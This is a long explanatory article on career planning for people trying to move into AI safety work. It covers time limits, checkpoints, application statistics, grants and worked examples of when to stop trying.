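# Setting a time limit and checkpoints on an attempt to enter AI safety work

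## What the advice says and who gives it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because people lose control of it or because a few people use it to take power. Some of the work is technical research into how AI systems behave and how to make them do what their designers intend, but much of it is policy, management, communications and day-to-day administration. People trying to get such a job are often told to treat the attempt as a trial by studying and applying for a fixed period, judging progress at set points, and keeping an alternative ready. Most of this advice comes from the career organisation 80,000 Hours and from advisers in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. No single document sets out all of the advice as a rule, and the sources differ on whether the attempt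 ever has to end.

In an invented example, a software engineer who has spent six years at a payments company has read about the risks of AI and wants to help. She is thinking of resigning to study AI safety full time. She has ten months of runway, which is how long she can live on savings without an income. She would spend the time upskilling, which means studying and practising, often unpaid, to qualify for a job or a fellowship. Fellowships in this field are fixed-term programmes for newcomers, usually with funding and a mentor.

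Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, wrote in its *Why AGI could be here soon* that there are hundreds of relevant jobs, most of them not technical. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Todd and a colleague asked 38 people who run organisations in the field how applicants could best build their skills. Courses from BlueDot came first, followed by the Talos Fellowship, the MATS Program and fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal. The engineer may not need any of these before applying, since according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a strong software engineer could apply for some research roles right away, even without a background in machine learning, though such a background helps. But Successif, which coaches mid-career and senior professionals into the field, reports hundreds of applicants for a single position, and sometimes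 over a thousand.

### Time limits and review points

A time limit is a date, fixed in advance, on which the attempt ends unless the person has met stated conditions. A checkpoint is an observable result, due by a set date, that she uses to decide whether to continue, change course or stop. The fallback is what she does after stopping.

People easily confuse a time limit with a review point, which is 80,000 Hours' term for a planned date or event at which to reconsider a career plan. A review point doesn't commit anyone to stopping. For the engineer in the illustration, a time limit would be "I return to paid software work on 1 September unless I have a job offer or a fellowship place," and a review point would be "On 1 September I look at how it is going." If August ends with two rejections and one encouraging email, she goes back to paid software work under the time limit but may carry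 on under the review point.

The fullest account of this kind of planning is *How to make your career plan*, part 13 of 80,000 Hours' career guide, which is also a book by Todd. The chapter starts from the premise that almost every career plan will change long before anyone completes it. It draws on *The Startup of You*, in which LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman recommends that people plan a career much as founders plan a company, with a broad aim and a readiness to test several approaches.

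Hoffman proposes an A/B/Z plan. Plan A is the preferred route or, for someone still exploring, a series of tests of several routes. Plan B is the nearby alternatives if Plan A fails. Plan Z is a temporary fallback that pays the bills if everything else fails. The engineer's Plan A might be a research engineering job at a safety organisation, Plan B machine-learning work at an ordinary company, and Plan Z payments software.

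Such a plan has no dates in it, so someone can write down what comes after Plan A and still not know when Plan A has failed. 80,000 Hours recommends setting a review point. Readers can choose a period, typically 6 to 24 months, and look at the plan again when it ends, or they can work out when they will next gain important information and reassess then. For example, publishing many papers in top journals is key to advancing in a university career, so an academic could commit to reassessing that career if she has not published a specified number of papers by a certain date.

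This is very close to a checkpoint with a time limit, since it has an observable result, a number and a deadline. But it lacks a consequence, because the academic who falls short only has to reconsider and may decide to stay.

Reviews and time limits also have opposite defaults. 80,000 Hours tells readers to ask at a review what they have learned since they last made a plan and whether it calls for a change. Someone who has learned nothing significant can probably stick with the current plan. With a time limit, the attempt ends if there is no result by the date. The first default seems right for most careers, because a person in a steady job who has learned nothing new loses little by staying in it. But for someone living on savings, six months in which nothing happened is itself a bad sign, and a person who treats it as a reason to carry on will miss that.

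### How long to prepare, and how long to try

Advice on AI careers sets shorter periods. On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do almost any job a person can do at a computer (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It thought it plausible that leading companies would build one by 2030. Todd's primer on AGI careers dates from the same month, and its narrated edition (Todd, 2025) came out on 31 March.

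For people with some work experience, roughly from the age of 25, Todd recommends spending 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and speaking to people in the field, perhaps doing a few short projects, and then applying for jobs. At ten hours a week, that takes between two weeks and about five months. The engineer could do all of it in the evenings and at weekends, and send her first applications before she resigned. If she didn't get a good job, Todd's advice would be to ask people in the field how best to position herself for the next 3 to 12 months, and then do that. If that didn't work either, Todd would recommend contributing from her current path, for example by donating or by preparing to switch when new openings appear. People at the very start of their careers may also find a round of applications worthwhile, but Todd expects most of them to need at least one to three years to build relevant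 skills first.

The primer also gives a range of 3 to 12 months, but as a trial period for people who are still uncertain what to do. Todd suggests they list roles they could aim for over the next two to five years, sort them roughly by impact, and pick out those with the best balance of impact and personal fit, meaning how well they are likely to do in a kind of work compared with others who might do it. They then look for small, quick tasks that would test their fit before they make a larger commitment. After that, they make a guess, try it for 3 to 12 months and re-evaluate. If the guess turns out badly, Todd suggests spending 6 to 18 months on anything that has an impact or builds career capital (the skills, connections, credentials and savings that improve later options).

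So the same number of months can serve different purposes. The engineer already knows her direction and would spend them becoming employable, so she will not have got what she wanted if they end without an offer. For an undecided person, who spends them finding out what suits him, a clear "no" after four months is a good result.

In an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, one writer argued that most people early in their careers in the movement should try technical AI safety research for a few months, or until they had good firsthand information that it did not suit them. The writer estimated that only 100 to 200 people were doing this research full time. The writer reasoned that nobody knows whether they could be very good at a kind of work until they try it, and that careers differ enormously in how much good they do. A person should therefore start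 with the work that would do the most good if she excelled at it, and move to the next option only on good evidence. The writer ranked technical safety research first.

A reader objected that months of self-study in machine learning take time from people headed for policy and could even set them back, and the author toned down several claims, changing "most" to "the plurality". In May 2023 the author withdrew that ranking. The author now thought that governance was more tractable and technical research less so, and that most early-career people should try to contribute to governance. The author still stood by much of the reasoning, including the rule of starting with the most important work and dropping it only for good reasons of fit. These changes affect which work to try but not the case for a trial of some months.

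### The 2026 playbook

Todd described what to do with those months in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May 2026. He called it a standard playbook and said many people had used it to make dramatic career changes within months.

Todd's advice begins with a crash course in the big problems, the main views on how soon powerful AI will arrive, the main ways of intervening and the main organisations. He points newcomers to a reading list of 11 essential pieces on the 80,000 Hours website and says that the most common recommendation after that is a BlueDot course. The newcomer then chooses a broad way of contributing, such as operations, policy, technical research or a specialism like law, and identifies organisations where she might work. Next she speaks to as many people in the field as she can, especially at those organisations. Todd suggests asking them how someone with her skills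 might help, and what she should do next to be in the best possible position for a given job in three months.

Then she applies as widely as possible to jobs and to fellowships, which last three months, a year or sometimes two. She spends any spare time on a portfolio project, a piece of real work she can show employers. Qureshi's (2026) written summary of the interview, *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, lists the same steps up to this point and adds that the right project depends on the role.

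The last step is to reassess. A newcomer with several offers takes the best one and reassesses in a year or two. Todd acknowledges that many of these jobs are very competitive, and advises someone with no offers to ask what she can do in the next one or two years to learn a useful skill, whether at a startup, in government or in a different cause. Alternatively, she can keep her present job and help from there.

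After a failed round of applications, a person can therefore continue the attempt, but in Todd's version she spends the next year or two learning in a job instead of in unpaid study. For someone with enough money for ten months, this is nearly as useful as a rule about when to stop. However, Todd sets no date for the reassessment, so a person who always has one more application outstanding can put it off for a long time.

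This advice appears in the transcript under a heading about breaking into AI safety in three months. Todd does not promise that, but Matt Beard, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours whose three-month transition guide Qureshi recommends, comes closer to it. Beard thinks that people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months if they are efficient and driven. He has spoken with hundreds of people who want to work on AI risk, and he reports that almost everyone he advised who found such work had followed the steps in his guide, which are largely Todd's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only people who succeeded, and Beard gives no figure for those who followed the same steps for three months and did not find work. He also says that people without much relevant experience may first need a year or so in an intermediate job outside the field.

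### Who tells people to stop

None of this advice from 80,000 Hours includes a rule for when to stop. The career guide, the primer and the playbook all recommend reassessment, and Beard's three months is an estimate of how fast a person can move, not a deadline for giving up. The forum argument for trying technical research left people free to quit if they found the early study completely boring and miserable, but did not require it.

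Successif sets no deadline either, but its advisers worry about people who keep studying. In over 400 sessions with more than 200 professionals, they have seen some spend too much time on skills because studying feels safer than applying, meeting people and building a portfolio. They call this "productive procrastination" and tell clients to be critical about how much time, if any, to spend on upskilling. A review point does little to prevent this, because someone who has just finished one course and found another can honestly report progress at every review.

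The one explicit stopping rule comes from a commenter in the forum thread *How many EAs failed in high risk, high reward projects?* (mariushobbhahn, 2022). The commenter, whose own attempt had failed, advised a reader who had just quit a job to set a hard deadline and return to the labour market if the work had not by then made real progress that somebody else was excited about. The commenter added that this advice rested on one person's experience in a very different economy.

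## Which checkpoints show whether someone is suited to the work

The commenter's deadline depends on someone else's opinion of their progress. Newcomers need that outside view because very capable people are sometimes insecure about how good they are and wrong about how good they could become, as Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) observed in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*.

A checkpoint also has to be something that most people who suit the work would pass and most others would fail. Suppose eight in ten engineers who would do well in AI safety could finish a certain project in a month, and only two in ten of the others could. If the engineer finishes it in that time, the odds that she suits the work quadruple. But if nine in ten people in both groups would complete an online course, completing it doesn't change the odds, however much she learned.

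### Studying and producing

Published work, replies from researchers, interviews and job offers are usually better evidence that someone is suited to the work than hours studied or courses finished, because they depend partly on other people's judgment.

The best data on this come from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Groups of mentors rank the applicants they want. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS counted how many kinds of AI safety activity each applicant had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher count than a randomly chosen unranked one about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The ranked applicant had more years of involvement 60% of the time, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. MATS suggests asking applicants what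 they have built, published or contributed instead.

In MATS (2026), a combined score for research skills, technical execution and soft skills did much better, at 82%. That figure overstates how well the score works, because MATS used the score to decide who went forward. Among applicants who reached the last stage, the figure was 68%.

Employers also want to see applicants' work. The 38 leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed strongly urged applicants to publish what they make, including projects, blog posts, videos and tools built with AI. Barnes (2025) explained in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that employers need to know that a candidate can do the work and is "proactive, energetic, and reasonable". But anyone can publish a blog post, and one that nobody in the field has read is little better as a checkpoint than a finished course.

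A reference from someone who has worked with the candidate is better still. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that they gave the most weight to having worked with a person directly or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. The reason is that they have too few senior people to supervise a hire who turns out to need a lot of help. For the engineer, a small project with a researcher who will later vouch for her may be worth more than a larger one she does alone.

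### The tests employers have named

The technical research review from 80,000 Hours, parts of which describe hiring as of 2023, lists several tests that a newcomer can try at home. In one, a hiring manager at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one should get an interview straight away. The test dates back to *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, which Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote in 2021. The library's maintainers decide whether to accept the change, so the newcomer also gets an outside judgment of the work.

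The other well-known test dates from 2022, when DeepMind was hiring for two of its safety teams. It told prospective research engineers that it would probably want to interview them if they shared the teams' interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in "a few hundred hours". Reproducing a paper means rebuilding its experiments from the published description and getting the same results. Three hundred hours is about eight weeks of full-time work. 80,000 Hours advises anyone planning to spend more than 100 hours on this to get feedback on their choice of paper first, and to post the code or a written account online as proof.

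People who want to lead research usually need a PhD. Rogers-Smith estimated in 2022 that an applicant needs roughly one first-author workshop paper, and one paper as about third author at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, for a decent chance at one of the top 20 machine-learning programmes. The 80,000 Hours review repeats the estimate, and both guides say that luck plays a part. Reaching that level can also take a year or two as a research assistant, so publications are a poor checkpoint for a six-month attempt.

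For theoretical work, the Alignment Research Center looked for people who were creative, had experience with algorithms or proofs, knew a broad range of mathematics and computer science, and had spent a long time thinking about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). None of these qualities has a set passing standard, so a candidate would need a researcher to assess them.

DeepMind and Anthropic were describing people they wanted to interview, and did not say that everyone else should give up. Some papers are very hard to reproduce, so an engineer who fails to reproduce one after 300 hours learns less about whether she is suited to the work than an engineer who succeeds.

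### Replication when AI writes the code

Both coding tests are older than the AI agents that can now do much of the work. Tristan Hume leads a team at Anthropic that began using a take-home coding test in early 2024. More than 1,000 candidates have completed it, and they were allowed to use AI. In January 2026, Hume reported in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that Claude Opus 4 had beaten most applicants under the same time limit and that Claude Opus 4.5 had then matched the best of them. Hume replaced the test with puzzles that look much less like the job. The World Bank's Development Impact department no longer treats clear, working code as a reasonable sign of competence when hiring research assistants, according to the bank's *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world*.

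These tests lasted hours and a replication takes weeks, but the same problem applies to replications, and it grows as agents manage longer tasks. A working copy of a paper's code no longer proves that the person who posted it could have written it.

A replication can still show judgement. In the MATS interviews, employers said that senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and to care more about research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and keep projects to a sensible size. Engineering skill is still valuable, though. Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the 2022 post, told Wiblin in an interview that building safety features into the company's Gemini models was raising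 demand for software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

The engineer should therefore write up her decisions along with the code: which result did not match, what she suspected, and how she checked. She could then ask an experienced engineer to question her about it for half an hour. She will face something similar anyway, since Anthropic tells candidates in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* to do take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless it says otherwise.

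### Cheap tests before expensive ones

People should get some evidence of whether the work suits them before they spend 300 hours on it. Beard, the 80,000 Hours adviser, recommends a "ladder of cheap tests", which starts with experiments that take a weekend or a few evenings. Someone might try a free technical course, write a blog post about a think tank's report, build a data dashboard or host an event. If the work bores them or makes them miserable, that is evidence too, but it is weak after one weekend because, as 80,000 Hours points out, people can come to enjoy work after they get good at it.

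A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted career advisers to publish such ladders for each priority field. The writer complained that existing advice on testing fit often came down to choosing a certain degree subject or being able to get into a certain job or graduate school. By the time students learn the answer, it is late to change course, and advice about degrees doesn't help people who have already left university. As a hypothetical first step towards technical safety research, the writer suggested learning to program, studying algorithms and then trying programming puzzles. Someone who disliked the puzzles, or could not usually solve one in about 30 minutes, might not suit the research and would have found out within a summer.

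The writer, who claimed no expertise in AI, worried that such tests might measure the wrong skill, and results from MATS suggest the worry was justified. Across three cohorts, scores on a timed coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. Mentors rated only people who had got in, so the test may still identify applicants who cannot code at all. But a high puzzle score would not prove that the engineer would do good research.

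Exercises that resemble the job should do better. In a proposal for a job-testing course, Hallgren cited a correlation of 0.54 between work tests and later job performance, the highest of any predictor that 80,000 Hours had listed. That still leaves about 70% of the variation in performance unexplained. Hallgren also pointed out that beginners cannot tell whether an exercise resembles the real work, so professionals have to give the feedback.

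Applying for jobs is a low-effort way to have professionals assess whether someone is suited to the work. Beard suggests sending perhaps 25% of applications to dream jobs, 50% to the roles the person is aiming for, and the rest to safer jobs outside the field that would build a particular skill for a year.

She can also ask others for an honest evaluation of whether she is on track. Rogers-Smith advises people to do this and to make it easy to answer no, for example by stressing how much it would help them to switch sooner to something they are better at. Most people dislike discouraging a stranger and will usually give a kind answer to a vague question. The engineer might write: "If I would be more useful elsewhere, hearing it now would save me months. Would you interview me on the strength of this project?"

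### Learning from rejections

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026, a rate of 5.7%. Of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track, alone or alongside other tracks, 17 got an offer. The programme's advice page gives the usual acceptance rate as about 4–7%. Comparable figures for other fellowships are hard to find.

One rejection proves little when acceptance rates are this low, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would do the work well, and the programme makes 57 offers, 30 of them to people in that group. Someone suited to the work is then more than four times as likely to get in as someone who isn't. Yet 170 of the 943 people rejected would have done well, so an applicant who started with a 20% chance of being suited still has an 18% chance after a rejection.

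How far she got matters more. About 24% of MATS applicants reached a work test or an interview. In the invented case that is 236 people, and if 100 of them are among the 200 who would do well, an invitation raises her chance of being someone who would do well from 20% to 42%. A second invitation from a similar programme would raise it to 68% if the two programmes judged her independently, but they would probably see much the same CV, so the true figure is lower. By the same arithmetic, three applications without an invitation would lower her chance from 20% to about 5%. She should record the stage each application reached as well as the final answer.

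Some people get in on a later try. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the applicants who had applied to an earlier cohort and 6.2% of first-timers. Nearly half of the ranked applicants had applied before. Some of the gap between the two rates must come from discouraged applicants not returning, so it does not mean that trying again more than doubles anyone's chances.

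Even a rejection at the last stage depends a good deal on chance. In three earlier cohorts, the information MATS had from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes fine ranking among the strongest applicants as "largely guesswork". Completed applications also rose from 878 to 2,210 in three cohorts, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, so an equally good application might succeed one year and fail the next.

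### Six months for one engineer

In this illustration, the engineer starts on 1 March and sets a time limit of 1 September. For the first month, she keeps her job and works on AI safety in the evenings. She writes down in advance what she will do at each checkpoint so that she cannot reinterpret a bad result later.

| Date | What she needs by then | If she has it | If she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
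| 1 April | A small published project, and an engineer in the field who thinks she is on track for interviews | She resigns and starts a full replication | She keeps her job and spends April testing a different kind of role |
| 1 June | A replication she can defend under questioning, and a work test or interview from at least one of ten applications | She applies for autumn fellowships and for more jobs like those that responded | She returns to paid work and continues in the evenings |
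| 1 September | A job offer or a fellowship place | She accepts it | She returns to paid software work, and keeps applying from there only if she has reached two final rounds |

At 35 hours a week, she has about 300 hours in April and May for the replication. If she has done the replication well by June but has no invitations, the problem may be her applications. Beard notes that organisations turn down some promising people for not showing that they understand the organisation's approach. She could allow herself one extra month, ask someone in the field to read her applications, and send five more.

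The dates also fit the fellowship calendar. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and in 2026 it accepted autumn applications until 7 June. Applicants for the summer cohort heard back two to three months after their deadline. If 2027 follows the same pattern, she would hear back in August, and the first form should take her only an hour or two.

A policy candidate could aim to publish a short memo and have a government or think-tank employee find it useful within one month, get an interview for a policy job or fellowship within three, and get an offer within six. An offer of a junior government post outside AI would count, because the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey valued general policy experience and thought one to three years of it was plenty.

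## How long to try, and what overrunning costs

The engineer chose 1 September partly because that is when fellowships reply. The reasons for setting any date are more general. She doesn't know how good her chances are, and each failure is some evidence that they are worse than she thought. Each month also uses up money and morale, and she may become worse at judging the attempt the deeper she gets into it. If all of this is true, she should decide before she starts when to stop.

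### Why people misjudge a long search

Research on ordinary job seekers supports much of this argument. *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* (Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, 2020) compared unemployed Americans' expectations of finding work with what happened to them. It mainly used a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which included 948 job seekers between 2012 and 2019. People had some idea of their chances, since those who put them one percentage point higher were about half a point more likely to find work. But people with poor prospects tended to be too optimistic, and people with good prospects too pessimistic.

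People who have been unemployed for a long time find work at a lower rate than people who have just started looking. A long search may itself reduce their chances, for example because skills fade, or the strongest candidates may find jobs early and leave the weaker ones still searching. Mueller and colleagues attribute about 85% of the decline to differences between people, though with a wide margin of error. A long run of failures is therefore mainly evidence about the chances a candidate had from the start.

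The job seekers in the survey judged their chances accurately on average when they became unemployed, but when asked again months later, they rated their chances as high as before or slightly higher. As a result, the long-term unemployed were far too optimistic. This is good evidence for fixing a date in advance, although it comes from unemployed people in general, not people who left a job to enter AI safety. The effect on behaviour also seems modest. In the researchers' simulation, correcting the mistaken beliefs reduced the share of workers unemployed for more than six months by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

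Rejections don't help much with deciding what to change, either. In *Not knowing how this ends*, a career-changer from aviation describes applying for jobs, programmes and incubators and getting steady rejections that "offer little information" about why.

### How many rejections are enough

An invented calculation shows how a limit might work. Suppose the engineer thinks each application has a 10% chance of ending in an offer. She holds this belief loosely, as if it rested on ten past applications of which one had succeeded. Statisticians call this a Beta(1,9) prior: a starting belief worth one success and nine failures. Each rejection adds a failure, so after *n* rejections her estimate is

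1 / (10 + *n*).

It falls to 6.7% after five rejections and 5% after ten.

Suppose also that the time, pay and morale she loses on each application are worth 4% of what the job would be worth to her. It is worth applying again while her estimated chance of success is above 4%. After 15 rejections the estimate is 1/25, or exactly 4%, so she would only break even on the next application. Another rejection could only lower the estimate further, so she has no reason to continue just to learn more. Fifteen rejections take three months if she gets five decisions a month, and seven and a half months if she gets two.

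Under these assumptions, she has a 62.5% chance of an offer from her first 15 applications. If they all fail, another 35 would give her a 59% chance. She would expect to send about 22 of those before she succeeded or gave up, and the burden of sending them would equal 88% of what the job is worth to her, which is more than a 59% chance of getting it is worth.

The break-even point depends heavily on her guesses. If an application costs 2% of the job's worth instead of 4%, break-even comes after 40 rejections. If she gives her 10% estimate as much weight as 50 past results, it comes after 75. So 15 isn't a number for others to copy, but a candidate who does this calculation with her own guesses can at least check later whether she still believes them.

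The calculation also assumes that applications are independent and that her skill doesn't change. Neither assumption is quite true. For example, employers who see the same CV may all turn her down for the same reason.

### When skill takes longer to show

A bigger problem is that people improve. If the engineer learns a lot in six months, she will be a stronger candidate than she was when she got her early rejections. Suppose that after the fifteenth rejection she finishes a project that raises her chance from 4% to 8%. With the other numbers unchanged, about a dozen more applications would then be worth sending.

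Talent for research may be especially slow to show. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, reported hearing from various researchers that less than six months of research is hard to judge and that one to two years is more realistic. The commenter also relayed a claim by the researcher John Wentworth that people have about five years of bad ideas to get through before they produce good ones. The commenter acknowledged that all this is second-hand. 80,000 Hours says people may need time, "possibly several years", to build their skills before they apply for technical roles, although it has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

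One study plan on the Effective Altruism Forum has seven levels, from the basic arguments about AI risk to original experiments. The author estimated at least 100 to 200 hours for each level, or 700 to 1,400 in total. That is 16 to 32 months at 10 hours a week, or about 4 to 8 months at 40. The author called the estimate very rough and had not yet become a research engineer. The engineer in the illustration could skip the level on basic programming, and she could stop after the sixth level, when the author considered people employable. She might need 500 to 1,000 hours for the remaining five levels, or three to six months of full-time study.

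Three months is probably too short for someone who wants to lead research, and may be too short for an engineer who is new to machine learning. They can instead set the limit in hours or outputs, such as 600 hours or two replications and one original experiment, and renew it if they meet a condition they wrote down beforehand. An aspiring researcher might plan for two years in blocks of six months, and start each new block only if a researcher who has read her latest work thinks it is clearly better than her previous work. Someone else should judge this because she may stay optimistic even when she shouldn't.

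### What happened to people who tried

Several people have publicly described their attempts. These accounts are self-selected, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed, but they do show some ways people lose time.

The commenter who advised setting a hard deadline had quit a job in 2017 and studied machine learning for about a year, roughly following a curriculum that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had described on a podcast. The commenter had discussed the plan with several people, including an adviser at 80,000 Hours. The commenter applied to OpenAI, the research organisation Ought and perhaps a couple of others, but received no offer. By then the commenter had burned out and didn't feel up to interviewing for ordinary machine-learning jobs, and went back to web development. The commenter now suggests a deadline of less than four to six months, and definitely less than 12.

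In the calculation above, four rejections lower a 10% estimate only to about 7%. Most of the year went on study, so counting rejections would not have stopped this attempt. Someone in that position also needs an end date, or a rule about how many applications to send by a certain month.

Another software developer began in early 2022, expecting the move into research engineering to take about six months. In 2023 the developer spent 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on a project that began at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. A workshop at NeurIPS accepted the resulting paper, but the developer thinks the team should have stopped when the camp ended and published what it had. Two applications to a bounty programme at the UK's AI Safety Institute took a few hours each, and one led to about three weeks of work and a payment. The developer considers that result more significant than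 taking part in MATS or ARENA, a technical training course. The developer advises starting with projects of one or two months that senior researchers or the community have approved. Setting a time limit for each project, as well as for the whole attempt, makes sense.

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a failed move into policy. A former developer in Canada took a master's degree, completed a government internship, and then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, as well as to organisations linked to the International AI Safety Report. None offered an interview. The writer stopped a year after the internship ended, having reached "a personal breaking point". Researchers and officials had said, "wow, you sound super-qualified", but an interview would have been a much better checkpoint than this praise. The writer asks readers not to generalise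 from one case and to look for a survey of people who have tried.

Jim Chapman's experience is the best counterexample to a strict limit. He was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant who had last applied for a job in 1994. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on the career change, met about 140 people and sent 21 applications, according to *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* (2025). In the first four months of 2025 he applied for 27 more jobs and had eight interviews with five organisations. MATS made him its operations director in June 2025, after 50 rejections, so he would have missed the job if he had stopped after 15.

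Chapman could keep applying because he worked part-time, had his family's support and had no strict deadline, which made each application a relatively small burden. After 50 rejections the invented calculation gives a chance of 1.7%, and another application is still worthwhile if the effort is worth less than that share of the job's value. His prospects were also improving. He reports that he already had the core skills he offered MATS, but in the meantime he had done contract work in the field, volunteered at a research startup for six months, and gained three people there who could vouch for him. His interviews were better evidence about his chances than the number of rejections.

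Daniel Ziegler got in much faster, as Wiblin and Harris reported in *PhD or programming?* (2018). He left a machine-learning PhD at Stanford, prepared for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. He worked from a list of 50 important papers, read one or two a day and reproduced a handful, sometimes coding for 12 hours a day. Six weeks at that pace could add up to more than 400 hours. He already had a computer science degree from MIT and a place on a leading PhD programme, so six weeks is not a reasonable target for most people.

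### What the months cost

Suppose the engineer takes home $60,000 a year and spends $30,000. The table shows what she would lose by resigning, or by working half-time for half her take-home pay if she could.

| | Pay lost in 4 months | Savings drawn in 4 months | Pay lost in 12 months | Savings drawn in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She resigns | $20,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| She works half-time | $10,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |

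Adding her lost pay to the savings she spends would count her living expenses twice, because her pay would have covered them. After four months she is $20,000 worse off than if she had kept her job. If she lets a four-month attempt run to twelve, she loses another $40,000 in pay and draws another $20,000 from her savings. Her $25,000 in savings lasts ten months at this rate, so she would run out of money before the twelve months ended.

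Lost pay also affects how many applications are worth sending. Suppose she has resigned and values the new job at $25,000 more than her old one. If she gets five decisions a month, each costs her $1,000 in lost pay, or 4% of that gain. At two decisions a month, each costs $2,500, or 10%, which equals her starting chance of success, so even her first application would only break even. A slow search of seven and a half months makes sense only if waiting costs her little, which usually means she is still earning.

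Studying 500 to 1,000 hours part-time takes about one to two years at ten hours a week, or six months to a year at 20. In the LessWrong discussion, another participant argued that a five-year hobby might be better than a two-year career. The commenter who had relayed the researchers' views replied that it is hard, though not impossible, to put 10,000 hours of practice into a hobby. 80,000 Hours warns that many people find independent study tough without structure or mentors, so resigning doesn't guarantee faster progress.

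### Grants that reduce the cost

Grants can replace some or all of the lost pay. Coefficient Giving accepts applications for its *Career development and transition funding* at any time and aims to review them within six weeks. Its examples include a software engineer who studies for three months towards a career in information security, and a physics PhD who spends six months on machine learning and interpretability projects. Recipients don't have to study full time. Robi Rahman used a grant for four months of part-time study and internships, and later worked at the research group Epoch AI.

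BlueDot Impact's Career Transition Grants usually range from $20,000 to $200,000, and it has awarded $5.3 million across 84 of them, an average of about $63,000. Recipients must work on the transition full time and cannot hold even a part-time job. Applicants list their milestones and decision points, and recipients send weekly updates and discuss with BlueDot whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. For shorter trials, BlueDot offers up to $20,000, which can cover time and living costs, and usually decides in about five days. These smaller grants average only about $3,200, little more than a month of the engineer's spending.

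EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017, and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that starts with about $1 million. Individuals can apply to the new fund, but it focuses on early-stage projects and organisations.

A fellowship can remove the cost. MATS offered fellows in its autumn 2026 cohort $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, which is at least as much as the engineer's take-home pay.

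Funding can also keep people in work that doesn't suit them. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, the writer concluded that interpretability research was a poor fit but already had funding for it. The writer helped with a collaborator's engineering instead, and later got an offer from the UK government's AI task force to work on evaluations. A grant recipient should ask early whether the funder would allow a change of direction.

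### Whether short AI timelines call for a shorter trial

Todd argues against rushing in his primer for 80,000 Hours, which is relevant to people who may feel that AGI is too close to allow a long trial. In March 2025 he wrote that AGI might arrive in three to five years, but that unusually good opportunities to help would probably continue for one to ten years afterwards. He therefore advised people to plan for 4 to 15 years, and thought that spending a year to become 30% more productive or influential was "probably a good deal".

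The arithmetic mostly supports Todd. Over 15 years, a year of preparation followed by 14 years at 130% of normal output produces as much work as 18.2 ordinary years. Over four years, the same plan produces only 3.9 years' worth, slightly less than starting immediately. The year of preparation is worthwhile if the period is longer than about four years and four months. By December 2026, the shortest period Todd considered has little more than two years left, so a year of preparation would be a clear loss if that period is right. Todd also expects the most important moments to come when companies first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures, which is a reason to give more weight to the later years.

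But this comparison is for someone who could start useful work today. The engineer has no offer yet, and she gains the 30% only if her preparation succeeds. Short timelines could also make the job worth less to her, because she would have fewer years in it, unless the work were much more valuable in those years. If the job's worth halved, each application would use up 8% of it instead of 4%, and she would break even after three rejections.

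Short timelines are a stronger reason to prepare for less time and apply earlier than to spend all her savings. If she could become 30% more productive in three months instead of a year, she would make up the missed work within about 13 months of starting to prepare. Todd tells people to prepare for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive, and in that case she will still need her savings.

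## What a Plan B is for, and the objections to having one

If the engineer has no offer by 1 September, she goes back to paid software work. This gives her an income but leaves open whether she is still trying to enter AI safety. After any missed checkpoint, she can extend the trial, look for a different role in the field, build skills in an ordinary job and reapply later, or give up the aim.

An extension makes sense if someone else has identified a specific cause of the failure that she can fix. If two employers tell her they liked her replication but wanted experience with large training runs, spending six more weeks getting that experience is a reasonable bet. Feeling close to success is not enough, because job seekers tend to stay optimistic whatever happens. A second fellowship, after a first that did not lead to a job, is also an extension. The stipend makes it cheap, but she should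 still ask why employers would answer differently afterward.

A change of role is better for someone who has found that she is weak at one kind of work, or that too many people want to do it. In the 80,000 Hours interview of May 2026, Todd said that many organisations are short of operations staff, whose work includes management, accounting, hiring and finding offices. He also mentioned communications and policy, and thought people could move into such roles in a couple of months without a background in AI. If the engineer has managed a team at the payments company, she may have more relevant experience for an operations job than for a research job.

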